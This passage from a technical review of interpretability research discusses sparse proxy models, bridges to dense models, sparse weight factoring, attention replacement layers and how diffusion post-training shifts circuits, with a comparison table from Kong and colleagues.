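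They used this method to change the dense model's choice of quotation mark and, less strongly, whether it ended a line with a colon. They describe the second result as consistent with a partial edit, and the whole exploration as preliminary. They trained a separate sparse model for each task and chose both channels by hand, so we can't infer from two successes how often such a transfer would work.

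The experiment is better evidence about the dense model's representations than about its circuits. It suggests that the dense model has a direction that represents the quotation mark type, and that later layers use it. It doesn't show whether the dense model computes that direction with two neurons, as the sparse model does, or in a more complicated way. The researchers also changed the residual stream at every token, so it is unclear which positions mattered. If changing it only at the opening mark had the same effect, that would be good evidence that a later attention head reads the type from that position, as in the sparse circuit.

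Gao and colleagues say their main hope is to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size. They also suggest bridging a sparse model to a stronger one on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception. Researchers would need to choose these inputs carefully, because a bridge trained on one kind of deception might miss the directions that matter for another, just as the bracket proxy missed those that matter for deeper nesting.

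### Factoring the target's own weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the target's existing matrices sparse. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, they approximate a weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others, so researchers can ablate it like a neuron. At the same prediction loss, this method needed less than 1 per cent of the data that other replacement methods did, and its circuits usually had fewer connections. They also replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small at once, but then had to train the nonzero values further to stop small errors from accumulating.

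By default, the method minimises the average of $\lVert hW-hAB\rVert^2$ over vectors $h$ from ordinary text, so the approximation is closest for directions that are common in that text. A direction that hardly occurs there can have a large error while barely raising the average. Friedman and colleagues found the same weakness in proxies fitted to training data. A second version treats all directions equally, but it devotes part of its limited number of weights to directions that the model rarely uses.

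Yan and colleagues measure whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient in the factored model, not in the original. They compare only replacements with nearly equal losses. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it does not show that ablating the same paths in the original would have the same effect.

### Replacement attention layers at Anthropic

Anthropic researchers also tried to build a readable replacement for attention, which transcoders leave unchanged. *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 research update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes an *attention replacement layer* with many more heads than the original. The researchers trained it to match the original layer's outputs on the same inputs, with a penalty that favours simple heads. They hoped each new head would do one recognisable job.

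The penalty for each head was

$$\big[\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1,$$

where $W_{QK}$ is the merged query-key matrix, $W_{OV}$ the merged value path, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ the sum of a matrix's singular values. Small examples show where the limits on $\beta$ come from. Suppose a head does two unrelated jobs, each of which adds a singular value of 1 to both matrices. Together they cost $(2\times2)^\beta$, and in separate heads they cost $1+1=2$. Separate heads are cheaper when $\beta$ is above ½. An induction head is different, because everything it matches on goes with everything it copies. If it matches on three directions and copies three, it costs $9^\beta$ as one head. Splitting it into one head for every pair of directions would cost 9, so it stays whole when $\beta$ is below 1.

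Some heads in the trained layer had clear functions, including what looked like induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Training many heads efficiently was hard, and the researchers had many possible penalties and settings to choose from but no clear metric for comparing the resulting versions. They could not resolve these problems and moved to simpler experiments, though they still thought the approach could probably work.

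One of those experiments used *multitoken transcoders*, whose units move information with a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers allowed each unit only one head, the transcoders needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that a single function is often spread over several heads, which is a reason for caution when comparing one head in a proxy with one in a target. But these transcoders reuse the target's attention patterns, so they can't be used to explain how the patterns arise. To study that, the team began breaking each head's attention scores into matching pairs of query and key features.

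### Further training can keep or change a circuit

Post-training for reasons other than readability can also change how a model works internally. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two ordinary language models with versions that others had trained further to fill in masked tokens in any order, using the text on both sides. Two of its four tasks, the "John and Mary" task and the task about years, need only the preceding text. The other two are filling a gap in a passage and combining given numbers to reach a target. For each model, the researchers kept the 1,000 connections that seemed to contribute most to the answer.

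| Task | Models | Overlap of connections (Jaccard index) | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary" | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| "John and Mary" | Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Filling a gap | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
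| Filling a gap | Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |
| Number puzzle | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Number puzzle | Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that training kept more of a circuit where the old method still suited the task, and changed it more where the model could now plan with the whole text. The change in depth supports this well. In both families, the important connections moved to much earlier layers for the last two tasks, moved less for the task about years, and did not move earlier for "John and Mary". The overlap supports it less clearly, since it was higher for filling a gap than for "John and Mary" in the Qwen pair and low for every task in the Llama pair.

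A low overlap can still include the connections that matter. On the "John and Mary" task, ablating the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1 per cent, while ablating the same number of unshared connections left it at 92.4 per cent. However, the shared connections may be the highest-ranked in each model, in which case they would matter more whether or not they were shared. For the number puzzle, the comparison covers only the prompts that both models solved, about a fifth of the total.

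This training made more changes at once than most: a new objective, new data and access to later text. The study can't separate their effects. Making attention sparse is a smaller change, but the number puzzle shows that a model can start from the target's weights, solve the same prompts correctly, and still have almost none of the target's important connections.

### Compared with separately trained proxies

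A proxy is easier to test against a standard model when it was made from that model. Head 5 in layer 3 of the sparse GPT-2 began as head 5 in layer 3 of the original, so the two are an obvious first pair to compare. Because the sparse model also started with the original's residual stream, a researcher can copy that head's output from one model into the other on the same prompt without first fitting a map between them. This may fail if training has shifted the stream too far, which would also be useful to know. The same experiment on a late-fusion model trained from scratch needs a way to match heads and a learned connecting layer, and either could cause it to fail.

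Starting from the target model's weights is weaker evidence that a proxy works the same way if training then pushes it towards a different solution, as pressure for sparse attention does. The evidence weakens further the more a method relies on training to make the model readable. If a proxy matches the target's loss after a strong penalty, the data allow a simpler solution, but the target may never have used it.

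Bridges could also connect models that aren't sparse. Researchers could train a separated architecture alongside an existing standard transformer, with bridges between the standard model's residual stream and the separated model's combined streams. This would give the separated model a link to a target model, which it now lacks. It would also test the closed routes directly, since mixed runs should lose accuracy on factual recall when late-fusion layers replace the standard layers that move looked-up facts.
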